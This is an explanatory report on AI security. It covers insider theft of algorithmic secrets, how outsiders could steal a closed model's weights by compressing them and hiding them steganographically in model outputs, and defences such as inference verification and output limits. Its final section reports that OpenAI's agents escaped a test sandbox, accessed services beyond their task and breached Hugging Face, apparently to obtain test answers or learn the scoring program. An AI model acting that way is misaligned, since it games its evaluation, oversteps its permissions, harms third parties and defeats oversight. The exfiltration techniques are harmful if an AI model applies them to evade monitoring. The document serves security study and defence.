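An older dispute did end in a conviction. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car programme (now Waymo), left in 2016 and joined Uber when it bought his start-up. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of the sentence.

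Stolen files leave records that a court can examine, but it is far harder to prove that an engineer has given a new employer an idea they remembered from the old one. The engineer may not even realise the idea was secret.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

A 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examines how attackers could obtain algorithmic insights, both from files and from people's memories. For the study, RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for documented cases.

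RAND asked the experts yes-or-no questions about whether each attack was feasible for each of the five classes of attacker, and whether security measures could reduce the risk. It then combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

These scores reflect how much the experts agreed more than how easy an attack would be. If every expert thinks an attack is barely feasible, all of them answer yes and the attack gets a high score. The panel was also small and consisted mostly of security specialists. Three participants had expertise in human intelligence, which is espionage that works through people, and only one had expertise in AI research.

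The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier work on weights and added six that matter specifically for insights:

- knowledge or files that former employees take with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- looking at a screen over someone's shoulder
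- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place

Elicitation is a particular risk because AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know exactly which details their employer considers secret.

The experts rated the human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, but an intelligence service has more of these routes available than an amateur. Amateurs have to rely on the methods open to everyone, such as tricking an employee or learning from a former one, which work mainly because people and companies make mistakes. An intelligence service can also bribe or threaten employees, or train an agent for years and then help them get a job at the target company, which RAND calls costly.

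An employee who means the company no harm can still be blackmailed into helping a spy. RAND describes how a spy may persuade someone to break a minor rule, then tell them it was a serious or even criminal breach and threaten to report them unless they keep helping.

RAND illustrates the risk from former employees with a 2025 indictment that is plainly Ding's, although RAND doesn't name him. He fits the category imperfectly, since he copied the files while he still worked at Google. The files also only partly fit RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. The software that coordinates thousands of chips probably qualifies, but the chip designs are doubtful because RAND excludes computing power.

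### Why an insider needs less skill

An outsider who wanted the same files would have had to get into Google's network, obtain the permissions of an employee who could read them, work out which of a vast number of documents mattered, and send them out unnoticed. Ding received network access and the necessary permissions when Google hired him, and his job taught him which documents mattered. Reading confidential documents was also normal for him, whereas an intruder doing so from a stolen account might have looked suspicious. Only sending the files out unnoticed took any effort, and published accounts of the case mention no software flaw that he exploited.

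Insiders have always been able to steal this way, so the method never had to spread from specialists to amateurs. The number of potential thieves depends mostly on how many people a company trusts with each secret.

### Vetting, compartments and logging

Companies can check the people they trust, limit what each can see, and record what they do with it. None of these measures replaces the others.

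Vetting works best against people who are already a risk when they apply. Level 3 of RAND's protections for insights includes screening new employees, and level 5 requires a government clearance or equivalent for work on certain insights. These checks might expose an agent prepared by a foreign intelligence service, though RAND considers even clearances imperfect. They would probably have missed Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before he copied anything. From level 4, RAND therefore adds checks that continue throughout employment, such as strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. These still depend partly on employees answering honestly, which Ding did not do at Google.

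Compartments limit how much one insider can take. At level 2, the simplest form, a team shares sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At level 3 the company keeps a formal list of who may see what, and at level 4 it also uses encryption to keep the compartments apart. At level 5, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. Compartments also reduce the number of people who could leak a secret. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, cutting the number who know it from 1,000 to 50 reduces the chance of a leak from about 63% to about 5%.

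Ding's files ranged from chips to software to networking, so limiting employees to the files they need for their work might have kept some of them from him. Employees could still take the files they do need, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A newer problem is that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a technique from a project that the employee has no permission to see.

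Logs show who opened or copied a file, but someone has to review them. Google's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct a year of Ding's uploads, but the company searched them only after he had resigned. RAND's level 3 therefore adds software that looks for unusual behaviour and systems that block sensitive files from leaving the network. These might have stopped Ding in 2022 if they had recognised the converted files. Level 4 adds mandatory holidays, because whoever covers an employee's job may notice irregularities the employee has been hiding.

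Another measure at that level is the "canary trap", in which a company plants false information to trace a leak. Like Mistral's watermark, it can help find the leaker but can't retrieve what leaked.

Monitoring is more useful for protecting weights than insights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and watch for unusually large transfers, so even an employee who is allowed to use a model may find it hard to take a copy. But monitoring can't track what researchers remember or say in private conversation. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that compartmentalizing insights was essential, but they disagreed about what further measures were needed. Some with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential for defending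 against a state.

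## Stealing a closed model's weights by intrusion

An outsider who wants a closed model's weights has to break into the developer's servers and send terabytes out before anyone stops the transfer. No such theft has been confirmed, so there is no first case from which to measure a diffusion lag. Researchers have instead asked experts what each class of attacker could do and tested parts of the theft on small models.

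### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Of the 32 people whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study, fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and two were specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled their list of 38 attack vectors, which fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
- using stolen or guessed credentials
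- defeating the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, such as those with no internet connection
- physical break-ins
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and blackmail

The researchers found evidence that attackers had used most of the vectors in real break-ins. They added some newer AI attacks because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, and a few secret techniques because several experts said attackers had used them.

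Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, to more than 80% for a 5. Four of the vectors show how differently the scores can rise.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with AI software that the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
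| Having zero-days available in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Almost anyone can exploit old flaws, as the attacks on Ray later confirmed. Organised groups are more capable than lone professionals of tampering with AI software. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026, which probably fell between OC2 and OC3, fits that row well. Criminals are much better at finding a single zero-day, for which OC3 scores 4, than at maintaining a supply of them. The supply matters in a long operation because a vendor may fix any one flaw before the attacker has finished. Only OC5 attackers are likely to reach an isolated network.

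Of the 38 vectors, none scores 4 or more for OC1, two do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The two biggest increases, of 11 vectors each, are from opportunists (OC2) to crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and from a state's standard operations (OC4) to its top-priority ones (OC5). A developer that can stop a state's standard operations may therefore still be far from stopping its top-priority ones.

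RAND counts eight attack vectors that are out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for a state. (By RAND's scores there are nine if you include a military takeover of the building, which scores above 1 only for OC5.) Many companies may not have thought about these vectors, because a company doesn't need to defend against them until a state takes an interest in it.

### How far to trust the scores

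The scores are rounded expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers describe the results as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence. Large supplies of zero-days were among the most disputed vectors, so the third row of the table is less certain than the first.

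A high score also doesn't mean that the attacker is likely to get the weights. It applies to one step, and for most vectors the assumed target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a theft takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

But a top cyber power can try more than once. If each attempt has a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 72%. Both calculations treat the steps and attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a defender who catches one attempt will look for the next.

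RAND thinks the scores may be too low for states. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Price is also a poor guide to what a state can afford, because an agency that already has an exploit for other operations can reuse it for much less than the $500,000 it might have cost to develop.

The scores date from before capable AI agents existed. The researchers marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. They didn't mark the discovery of zero-days, although *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities. Distillation has also changed a great deal. The experts gave it a 2 for OC4 and a 3 for OC5, and two years later American agencies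 accused six companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The comparison is only rough, because copying some of a model's skills is easier than reproducing the model.

### The barrier of size

Whichever way intruders get in, they still have to move a very large file out. The time this takes is

time = size / (compression factor × rate of outflow)

Copying a one-terabyte file of weights at 1 megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, copying it takes about 17 hours.

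An ordinary home connection can carry 1 megabyte a second, enough to move a terabyte of weights in about 12 days. But a thief may have to send data far more slowly to avoid attracting attention. At 10 kilobytes a second, the same terabyte takes more than three years, by which time the model may be worth little. Compressing the weights sixteenfold reduces that to 72 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast a careful thief could steal a model's weights. In the paper's scenario, the thief has taken over a server that answers customers' requests. The thief can read the unencrypted weights but can't enter the building to copy them onto a drive. The developer inspects everything the server sends and would notice anything that didn't look like an answer, so the thief hides the data inside ordinary-looking answers (steganography)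 and sends them to accounts the thief controls. The theft fails if the developer notices it before the copy is complete.

The rate of outflow in this scenario is the number of accounts, times the output each receives in a day, times the share of that output that can carry hidden data. For a model of roughly GPT-4's supposed size, 3.6 terabytes, Brown and colleagues assumed at most 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of at most a tenth. At those upper limits, their formula gives these times:

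| What each account receives in a day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than the compression. A thief can send out far more data through a service that produces video than through one that produces text, and a company that adds speech to its chatbot makes its weights easier to steal as a side effect.

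The paper probably overestimates how many accounts a thief would have. Its figure of 200,000 is only 0.2% of the 100 million daily users it assumes, but more than eight times the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies together. With 24,000 accounts, stealing the compressed weights through text and images would take about a month instead of 3.7 days.

Speed also affects the thief's chance of finishing. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the chance that it goes undetected for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%. A thief who sends only text then has about one chance in 400 of stealing the full model, but an 83% chance with 32-fold compression. The result depends heavily on *p*, which is assumed without data. If *p* is 1%, the 83% falls to 15%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier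 thief is probably easier to catch, which a fixed *p* doesn't account for.

### What compression does to the model

Developers commonly compress models by a factor of two to four to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further, because the compressed model still has to answer quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights more heavily for the transfer, then repair the damage by training the model a little more. Brown and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

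| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam at 1.15 bits. The paper calls this level of compression sixteenfold, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The exam probably understates the damage, because on ordinary web text the repaired model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

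The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression, almost half of its advantage over guessing. At about fivefold, the new method was no better than an existing one designed to make models less expensive to run. One possible reason is that the larger model was repaired with 50 million tokens of training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. A thief with more processors could train for longer, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss that would recover.

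Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could compress a model's weights 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. The upper end depends on Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. They could compress its weights about 160 times with little numerical error, but they lacked the resources to test fully whether the compressed model still worked. There is reason for caution, because compression degraded their own 7-billion-weight model more than the smaller one, despite evidence that larger models are easier to compress.

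The main conclusion holds even at a lower compression ratio. At fourteenfold compression, stealing the GPT-4-sized model through text and images would take about eight days instead of 118. At fivefold compression, it would take 24 days. A thief who can send only text would still need more than a year in either case. Compressing the weights also takes processor time on the hijacked server, which the developer might notice. The model of the theft leaves this processor time out.

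### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It made compression only 3 to 10% harder, which would add at most a few hours to a four-day theft.

The second defence was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that fragments a thief copied one day would not fit those copied the next. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris came up with the idea and also described how a thief might undo the changes. In the paper's tests of that method, a single layer of a model could quickly be made useful again, but restoring a whole model was much harder. The defence may therefore make theft harder, though nobody has shown by how much.

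They preferred the third, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights that records the time and the server. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can tell where it came from and perhaps how the thief got in. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor, and they could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But that is about 1/800 of the training they gave their own smaller model after compression, and they didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. Like the watermark on Mistral's leaked model, it doesn't prevent theft. If a state keeps a stolen model inside its own agencies, the developer may never get a copy to examine.

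### Checking the answers

Two months before that paper appeared, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to catch a thief who hides weights in a model's answers. One author works at Anthropic.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one with a random number. The computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the question and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. The developer logs all three, along with the answer sent out. A separate server repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers and compares the tokens. A thief who wants to hide data in an answer has to choose tokens that the unaltered calculation would not have produced.

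The match is never perfect, because processors round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. In the paper's experiments, this left more than one possible token at about 2% of positions. The check has to accept any token that rounding could have produced, so a thief can still hide a little data by choosing among them.

A free choice among *n* tokens can carry log₂ *n* bits, so an unchecked server with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could hide up to 17 bits in each one. It can hide nothing where only one token is acceptable. If 2% of positions allow a choice between two tokens, which carries one bit, and the rest allow only one token, the average is 0.02 bits per token. This simplified estimate assumes that the thief's accomplice outside doesn't know the seed. In tests on Qwen3-30B, a larger open-weight model, checks limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server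 could send.

They conclude that the check makes stealing the weights take more than 200 times as long. In their example, a server sends out a terabyte a day, so a thief who could use all of that traffic could steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day. With the check, the theft would take over 200 days. The thief could go faster only by sending tokens that the check flags.

For text, the method tested by Rinberg and colleagues would multiply the times in the earlier table by roughly 20, not 200. The factor of 200 assumes that the thief could otherwise use all of each answer, but Brown and colleagues already limit the thief to a tenth, which the method would reduce to 0.5%. The estimate is rough because the papers don't measure hidden data in quite the same way. Stealing a compressed model sent as text would then take about ten years instead of 188 days. The fastest thefts in the table use images,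 speech and video, on which Rinberg and colleagues did not test their method.

It is less clear how many honest answers the check would flag, because the paper gives two different rates. The abstract puts false alarms below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in ten thousand. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the first rate, while only about one such answer in twenty would contain any at the second. At either rate, a security team could look for accounts or servers with unusually many flags, but blocking every flagged answer would be practical only at the second.

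The check can use a small random sample of answers. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and a thief uses 1% of them, a sample of 100,000, or 0.02% of the traffic, would include 1,000 of the thief's on average. Repeating an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

The scheme works only if the log is complete and safe from tampering, the thief cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and the thief does not control the second server. An intruder skilled enough to take over the first server might try to take over the second too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the second server, which is easier than isolating the main service because nobody is waiting for its answers. They exclude physical theft and every channel other than the model's answers, so the scheme would not stop a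 thief who finds an unguarded backup of the weights.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A simpler defence is to limit how much data can leave the servers. RAND includes limits on the output rate at SL4 and wants hardware to enforce them, since an intruder who controls a server's software could switch off a limit set in software.

The limit on outgoing data would have to be very low. For the theft of a terabyte to take a year, it would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second, or 2.3 kilobytes a second if the thief can compress the file fourteenfold. In the scenario of Brown and colleagues, 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, which comes to 3 terabytes a day, or about 35 megabytes a second. That is roughly a thousand times the 32-kilobyte limit. A limit set just above this legitimate traffic would still let out about 3 terabytes of the 3.6-terabyte model each day, if the thief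 could use the whole allowance.

A limit on outgoing data would work much better on a model that few people use. If 50 researchers each read ten pages of output a day, they need only 1.5 megabytes a day between them. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than a century to steal, even if the thief compressed them first. Researchers who run AI agents or move large files would need far more data, but the limit could still be low enough to slow a theft. It would be particularly useful for a new model that the developer is still testing, which may be the one a thief wants most.

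The experts in the RAND study argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different kind of model.

On a popular service, limits are more useful when combined with other measures. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the software that makes images and speech, with a narrow connection between them. A thief on the language model's servers could then send data out only as text, and checking the model's answers would reduce how much data the text could carry. The limit also has to cover all the servers together. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, possibly before anyone can react.

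### Protecting the weights in hardware

Limits and checks are defenses against a thief who can already read the weights. Encryption can prevent the thief from reading them in storage, but a normal processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing partly solves this problem by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine and its administrator aren't supposed to be able to read. The hardware releases the decryption key only to approved software.

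Experts who disagreed about much else told RAND that this was the right next step. In mid-2024 the technology was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use with large models. Experts consulted for a 2026 paper by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights the eighth, so they evidently still considered both unfinished. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work for companies that sell security services to AI developers or monitoring tools for AI agents.

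A module of this kind would hold the weights and run the model internally, sending only answers to other machines. An intruder who took over the server next to it could still use the model but would find no weights there to copy. Ordinary security modules are built to guard small keys and are too slow for a large model, so this one would have to be faster. Even then, some attackers could try to open the hardware. The experts gave this attack a score of 1 for the first three attacker classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

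RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that security doesn't depend on any single barrier. At SL5 it would also keep weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in use for customers. This is a serious exception, because a company earns money from a model by connecting it to the internet. In 2024, RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

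### Running a stolen model

A thief who has the weights still needs a way to run them. RAND lists only two requirements, processors and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. It thinks a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. In practice, the thief also needs serving code and engineers who can make it work. Free inference servers such as vLLM run many open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unusual design that they don't support.

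The processors needed to run a stolen model are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, so two rented machines with eight processors each would be enough for light use. Together they would cost about $200 an hour, based on $98 per machine, the highest price Oligo used in its estimate for the ShadowRay attacks. At that rate, an OC2 attacker's entire $10,000 budget would last about two days, and an OC3 operation's $1 million would last about seven months. Criminals might not have to pay at all, since the gangs that hijacked Ray clusters already controlled far more hardware than this.

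A thief who compressed the model heavily also has to repair it through further training. That takes people who know how to train large models, and normally several times as much memory as running the model. Serving millions of customers would take a data centre, but many thieves would not want to do that. An intelligence service that wanted a model for its own analysts or hackers could run it on a small fraction of that hardware.

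A crime syndicate could probably run a stolen model if it hired a few good engineers, or it could publish the weights or sell them to someone better equipped. A rival AI company already has the processors, code and staff to run the model. It could also distill the model into one of its own without creating false accounts or having the developer monitor its requests. A state with a strong AI industry can use that industry's staff and machines, while one without it would have to rent hardware abroad or find a partner.

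The break-in and the transfer are harder than what comes afterwards, at least for the attackers most likely to succeed. A slow theft can also make the stolen model less valuable. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If a thief needs 200 days to copy a model, other developers may by then be able to build something similar for much less than the original cost.

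## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The experts who scored these attacks for RAND in 2024 had human attackers in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out one step after another until it reaches a goal. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had not asked them to attack another company. Neither company mentioned stolen weights in its account that month, but the breach is the best evidence so far of what agents can do against a real company that runs AI infrastructure.

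### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort alerts from its security systems, and it detected the breach from a combination of those alerts. The company announced the breach on 16 July, three days after the intruders' last recorded action. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish. The company didn't know who ran the agents or which model they used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

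The investigators had to review a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

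The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers, so they never sent the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The model helped them complete an analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Two months later, American agencies accused its developer, Z.AI, and five other Chinese companies of illicit distillation.

Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Jake Moore of the security company ESET warned in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* that more companies would switch to models without such safeguards. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. That should help in a future attack, but a company that applies only after a break-in may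 lose hours.

### OpenAI's admission and the August reports

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The agents had left a test environment meant to isolate them and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and broke in to get them.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the discovery apparently came after the attack was over. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. The programmer Simon Willison compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they no longer worked.

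A week after the admission, OpenAI added that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read what was in the other two.

The legal position is unclear. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American computer-fraud law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. He also thought there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done the same.

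Two longer reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical account, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page joint analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the outside analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. METR worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

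The outside investigators had access to the company, but the period they examined left out much of what led to the attack. OpenAI's own report covers some of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

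In July, both companies thought the agents were looking for the test's answers. But METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, which would also have helped them cheat.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face first reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used, and had moved through several of its internal clusters. On 27 July it published a more detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed, from their names and files, to belong to the test or a related test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

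Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, or the software it publishes. But the agents had reached the systems that manage its source code, and an attacker with a different aim might have tried to change something there.

Most models on Hugging Face are free to download, so attackers have little reason to steal them but could gain much more by tampering with them. Developers who download a popular model expect it to be what its maker uploaded, and a single hidden change could reach thousands of companies, much as the altered versions of LiteLLM spread through a trusted package site. Moore told ITPro that criminals already insert malware into AI components because developers are quick to trust them.

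Companies also keep private models and data on the site, and a thief with the right access token could copy them. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

Such a site is also hard to defend. Willison (2026) quotes Martin Alderson, who wrote that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code through more interfaces than he can count. Unlike a bank, Hugging Face cannot easily refuse to run programs that strangers send it, because processing strangers' files is a large part of what it does.

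### How much skill the attack took

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Business Standard that the agents took only hours to carry out a hack that would take even a talented human a couple of weeks. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's timeline. The roughly 17,600 actions the company recovered span about 108 hours, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Perhaps the sources meant only the decisive part of the break-in.

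Over the full 108 hours, the agents were about three times as fast as a person who needs two calendar weeks. If two weeks instead means 80 hours of work, the agents were no faster than the person.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze. If each of the 700 had worked for one hour, the total would be 700 hours, almost nine times the human's 80. The attack was fast more because OpenAI could run so many agents at once than because any one of them was quick.

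The number of agents can also be misleading. The recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is few for an agent that can act every few seconds. Hugging Face probably didn't recover every action, but many of the agents may have done very little.

Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face's investigators thought that agents let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster. Rob Joyce credited this persistence with getting attackers into large networks. It takes human teams months of salaried work, but agents don't get bored, and OpenAI could run hundreds of them over a weekend.

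The agents succeeded partly through persistence, but they also used previously unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts at least three across the two companies' systems in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An attack that took one professional two weeks would be an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, but only an exceptional professional could find and combine three new flaws alone in that time. The break-in looks more like the work of an OC3 team.

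In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agents stood out for their ability to combine several vulnerabilities and keep going into a live system. He said they had not invented a wholly new way of hacking. Most human attackers don't either, and combining vulnerabilities in this way still takes considerable skill.

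### Whether earlier tests gave warning

In an analysis published the day after OpenAI's admission, Epoch AI argued that earlier tests and expert assessments had given good reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards off, though nobody could have predicted the exact details.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on realistic simulations of a company's network. Both models consistently took over the whole network, which the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several new zero-days in real software and mobile devices while it worked on other problems. Both models had also scored well above the earlier trend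 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

This evidence is fairly strong because most of it concerns a model that took part in the attack. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that outsiders could not test. Epoch AI was also explaining the attack after it happened, when it was easier to find the relevant tests.

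It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted that the agents would choose to attack. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a separate post by abstatisticalconsulting, who also wrote Epoch AI's analysis, discusses the test, ExploitGym. In each of its 869 tasks, the model receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to take control of the program. Under the standard instructions, using an unrelated flaw does not count as success, so breaking into another company was far outside the task, unless OpenAI had changed the instructions.

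The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the tasks are possible in the standard version, which leaves roughly 260 to 350 that no model can solve without cheating. OpenAI may have used a harder version in which even more tasks are impossible. An agent that keeps trying after days on such a task has only cheating left to try.

Before the breach, there was some evidence that models might attempt such an attack, though less than there was that they had the skill. In a similar earlier incident, the UK institute mistakenly gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the system that ran the test. OpenAI had also received a warning that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack.

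### Weak isolation

Several experts blamed OpenAI's precautions more than its models' ability. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". A sandbox is an isolated place to run risky programs. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should have found a way to cut the test off completely from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of its setup.

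OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its models from helping with attacks, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Saxe says such tests are normal. But without those safeguards, the company depended on isolation and monitoring, and both failed. Casper was surprised to read in another OpenAI post that the company had only just started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions. Previously, it had apparently judged each step separately. Alderson suggested that OpenAI had probably been running a huge number of tests at once, which may help explain why nobody noticed this one.

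In the UK institute's test, the model's attempt on the test system set off a security alert, and the incident went no further. This supports the view that a lot can depend on someone noticing early, although we don't know whether that model was as capable as OpenAI's.

Weak isolation explains why a test turned into a real attack, but not why the attack on Hugging Face succeeded. Better isolation at OpenAI would not have strengthened Hugging Face's own defences against someone else's agents. After the breach, Hugging Face promised that serious alerts would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker. Even so, the agents had to find a way through a working company's defences. Saxe also thought that the models had changed more than the testing had. Careless isolation had mattered less when a model that escaped could do little outside.

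### What an outside attacker could reproduce

OpenAI wrote that its models used a "substantial" amount of computing to get from their test to the internet. An outside attacker would already have internet access and wouldn't need that step. Hugging Face also accepts files from the public, so an outsider could have started an attack on its systems from much the same position.

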